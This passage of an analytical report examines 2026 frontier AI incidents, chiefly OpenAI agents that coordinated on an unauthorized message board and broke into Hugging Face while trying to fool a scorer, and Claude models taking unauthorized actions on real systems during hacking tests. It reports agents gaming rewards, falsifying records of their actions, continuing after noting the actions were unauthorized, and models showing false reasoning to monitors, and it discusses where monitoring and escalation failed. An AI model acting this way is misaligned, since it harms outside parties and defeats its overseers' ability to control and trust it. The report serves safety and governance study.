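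The employees were also divided over what to do. Some thought that the problem had a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). A middle option was to keep future models for internal use. Some employees complained that their executives were out of touch with the risks and likely to put profit first. There were also fears about the models themselves, which get better at cheating to earn their training rewards as they become more capable. Some models now show false reasoning to satisfy the people who monitor them. The employees' testimony is therefore evidence for both the organizational view and the alignment view.

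An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen safety. The year's worst incidents support the first point, because they happened inside evaluations, before any release. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. On 18 November it had announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had also introduced a system called Control Room that lets staff watch and stop the computing tasks that models run inside the company. The publication adds that outsiders cannot check the employees' claims while the models remain secret.

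In July 2026, a larger group of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed their own names to a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for regulating the speed of AI development. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, the signatories wanted the ability to pause but did not want a pause yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter shows that worry about the industry's speed is common and respectable inside the companies. It is not evidence that staff distrust their own managers, since some of the managers signed it.

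An anonymous survey of all employees would be a better guide than any of these sources. The EU's code of practice already lists such surveys as evidence of a healthy risk culture, and a company that disagreed with its former employees could publish the results.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". In it, the center declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had asked researchers in earlier work to improve safety culture with benchmarks and questionnaires. At least 80 people had signed the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately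 respond to The National.

The best-known signatories are outsiders, including Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. They can judge Anthropic's public conduct, but they are not well placed to say whether its engineers can report a fault without fear. They cite the removal of the pause pledge from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and the center alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Both charges concern governance and are easier to check than a claim about culture. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement does not test Anthropic's models either.

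### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many copies of the models worked on separate tasks as agents, which can use software tools by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack.

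Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from the testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

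For the organizational view, the important events came earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to follow the warnings:

- Late May. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and discovered that agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
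- 5 July. After the agents' activity had caused an outage, responders found that they had taken control of an internal service. Staff shut the service down and rebuilt it. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or did not see its significance.
- 7 July. The hacking tests resumed. A day later the agents had a new message board.
- 19 July. A security alert led to a wider investigation, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

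According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Between 27 June and 5 July, as with the Chernobyl shutdown rods, some people in the organization knew the crucial fact, but the people deciding whether to continue did not. This could have happened without any manager suppressing information. The agents' behavior looked partly like a security problem and partly like an alignment problem, and OpenAI now says that such cases do not always fit its usual categories. It plans to define which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run, which suggests that these rules were unclear before.

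OpenAI also had safeguards that it was not using in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Applied crudely to the 700 attackers, that would leave seven, and perhaps fewer, since many agents joined because others already had. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not cover these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from the incident. Even so, OpenAI did not need to invent a new kind of safeguard, and it had protected its customers' use of its models better than its own.

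The evidence for the alignment view is just as good. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside their task or unethical, and went ahead anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. One agent stopped because it recognized the action was unauthorized, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, so the models were capable of behaving differently. OpenAI found that both elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which one of the investigators wrote in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

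Industry coverage of the breach was similarly divided. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance, while CyberScoop reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The outside investigation cannot settle how much the organization contributed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All the missed warnings came before this period. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although they say they noted every important removal. They took no payment, and they praise the access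 they received to over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their account of what the agents did is therefore fairly independent, but the account of what OpenAI's managers did comes from the company itself.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give outsiders the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. METR has since asked for independent investigations of root causes, including whether a developer's planned remedies would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR is mostly concerned with causes in the model's training. To learn why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, an investigator would also need to interview them and ask what had happened to colleagues who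 stopped a test unnecessarily.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were working in a third party's test environment where the internet connection had been left open by mistake, so they did not need to break out. Less than a week later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

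Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first problem is motivated reasoning. In the July cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and when the models saw evidence of a real connection, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic calls these findings preliminary. It had described both problems in the safety documents for earlier models, so the company was testing models with faults it already knew about, at least in general terms.

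Anthropic also says that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they took place in somebody else's environment. This is true in a narrow sense, but the company had chosen to rely largely on one barrier, the configuration of that environment, and mostly reviewed samples of the test records afterward. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In Leveson's terms, it had delegated a control and received no reports showing whether that control worked.

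OpenAI had another, smaller incident in September, when an internal system took advantage of a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the models did | Organizational condition that contributed | What changed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Communicated without permission, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems | Staff did not escalate early signs far enough, and the usual safeguards and monitors did not cover internal tests | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold; it required monitoring of tests and began rewriting its escalation rules |
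| Anthropic's third-party tests, reported 30 July | Gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents | Anthropic relied on a single barrier, which was misconfigured, and did little live monitoring | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks; it added automatic blocking and set conditions for testers |
| UK AI Security Institute test, reported 4 August | Took unauthorized actions on the live internet | Testers gave a model with reduced safeguards real internet access | Anthropic now works with testers to decide whether they can detect and halt such actions before a test with internet access |
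| OpenAI, September | Gained limited internet access | A configuration error | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |

### Which view the incidents support

One way to divide responsibility is to ask whether changing only the organization, or only the model, would have prevented the harm. In the Hugging Face case, either change would probably have been enough, so the case supports both organizational and model-focused explanations. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until it understood the message board, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face in July. If the agents had stopped when they found that their tasks were impossible, there would have been no harm even if nobody had noticed them.

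The July incidents at Anthropic also support both views, but the organizational failure was more ordinary. Somebody left a connection open, and a second layer of protection would have caught the mistake. The government test best supports the alignment view, since the model's access was intentional and no barrier failed. Better monitoring might have ended the run sooner, but poor monitoring would not explain why the model acted as it did. Too little is public about OpenAI's September incident to conclude much from it, but it led to a pause less than four weeks after the company published its plan for stricter isolation.

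However, this way of dividing responsibility understates how much the organization shapes the model, as Anthropic's account of its training shows. Developers train agents in "environments", which are tasks with a way of scoring the result. If an environment rewards cheating, or is impossible to solve honestly, the model learns to cheat. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. In April, before the incidents became known, it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent for faults that ranged from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Factories have similar problems when production outgrows quality control and reviewers become too ready to dismiss alarms.

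Anthropic then tested what bad quality control does to a model. It trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to satisfy a scorer by giving advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and used a much higher concentration of bad environments than real training would. But the result supports the idea that an organization's habits affect whether its model is aligned in the first place, as well as how it handles the model afterward.

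The alignment view has a strong reply, which is that organizational remedies may not work on future models. The remedies for the Hugging Face case rely on monitors that read the agents' written reasoning. Those agents researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained some falsified action, but the agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right that newer models sometimes give false reasoning, the same monitors might detect nothing on a day like 27 June, even at a well-run company, in which case better escalation rules would not help.

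The pauses are also evidence on a different question, raised by Arnold in 2023: whether an AI company can stop at all. Both companies made some sacrifice to stop parts of their work in 2026. OpenAI moved staff from other projects to security, safety and alignment. Anthropic had temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort that began in April. It did this after dropping its pledge to pause, so it did not need a written promise to slow down.

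But most of these pauses were short, covered only some activities, and followed an embarrassing incident. Decisions that no public accident forced are better evidence about culture. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after staff noticed signs of cheating. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. These are good signs, though both companies gave up much less than they would by halting training indefinitely.

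OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts may matter more than the pauses. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to stop the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on 27 June it would have fallen on whoever wanted to stop the test. Wasil and colleagues proposed a similar burden of proof for whole companies. The rule will work if nobody punishes a responder for stopping an expensive run over a false alarm.

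### The replies to Robinson

Zvi Mowshowitz collected several replies to Robinson's essay, including one from Joshua Achiam, who in 2021 had accused people worried about existential risk of rejecting ordinary safety engineering. Achiam called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and agreed that AI safety had not sufficiently adopted professional practices from other fields. He thought the companies' habits had been good enough for the models of 2025 but no longer were. He also said Robinson had not arrived at OpenAI with fixed opinions about existential risk.

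Achiam's reply slightly weakens his earlier charge. In 2021 he blamed the missing engineering on a particular group of thinkers. Five years later it was still missing at OpenAI, which had large product and research teams and strong commercial reasons to prevent accidents. If the premise of superintelligence had been the main obstacle, people who did not share it should have brought in the aviation engineers long before.

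Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He thought it might have made sense briefly in the days of GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020, but no longer did. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed, calling it "a massive success". Roon argued that if it is now too dangerous to make models much more capable, the industry learned this through iterative deployment.

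Brundage then clarified that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objected to releasing products with known flaws when this gets them out faster without teaching the company anything sooner, and he thought the phrase had given people a license to be sloppy. This position is better than his first, partly because it is testable. For each launch, a company could list the flaws it already knew about and what it expected to learn by releasing the product before fixing them. If the answer was usually "nothing", roon's defense would not apply to those launches.

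The Hugging Face attack fits neither side's argument well. It happened during an internal test of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI therefore did not learn about the danger from customers, and more cautious releases would not have prevented the attack. Step-by-step release works when early errors are small, visible and reversible, and a company can make them so by limiting who uses the product. An internal test of a model that can attack other people's computers needs the same limits, and OpenAI had assumed that isolation provided them.

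Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's safety culture is badly broken, and he thinks no law or safety plan can work without a strong culture, because people who want to evade a rule will find a way. He rates Anthropic's culture higher, but he has met people there who think that all the remaining problems are ordinary ones and that Anthropic will manage because it is better run than its competitors. He disagrees with Robinson about what a good culture could achieve. He argues that the practices of a nuclear plant would be a great improvement, but that they suit the systems of six months earlier and would not be enough for superintelligence.

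This criticism applies to Robinson's first demand, that AI companies use the safety expertise of other fields. It applies less well to his second, that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers develop new science to ensure that such systems make safe choices when nobody is watching. Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that he considers alignment a problem of science rather than engineering because "we don't know how" to solve it, a view close to Yudkowsky's. To meet the second demand, companies would have to stop at roughly the present level of capability until that science existed, and Robinson had just left a company that he did not trust to take even ordinary care between launches.
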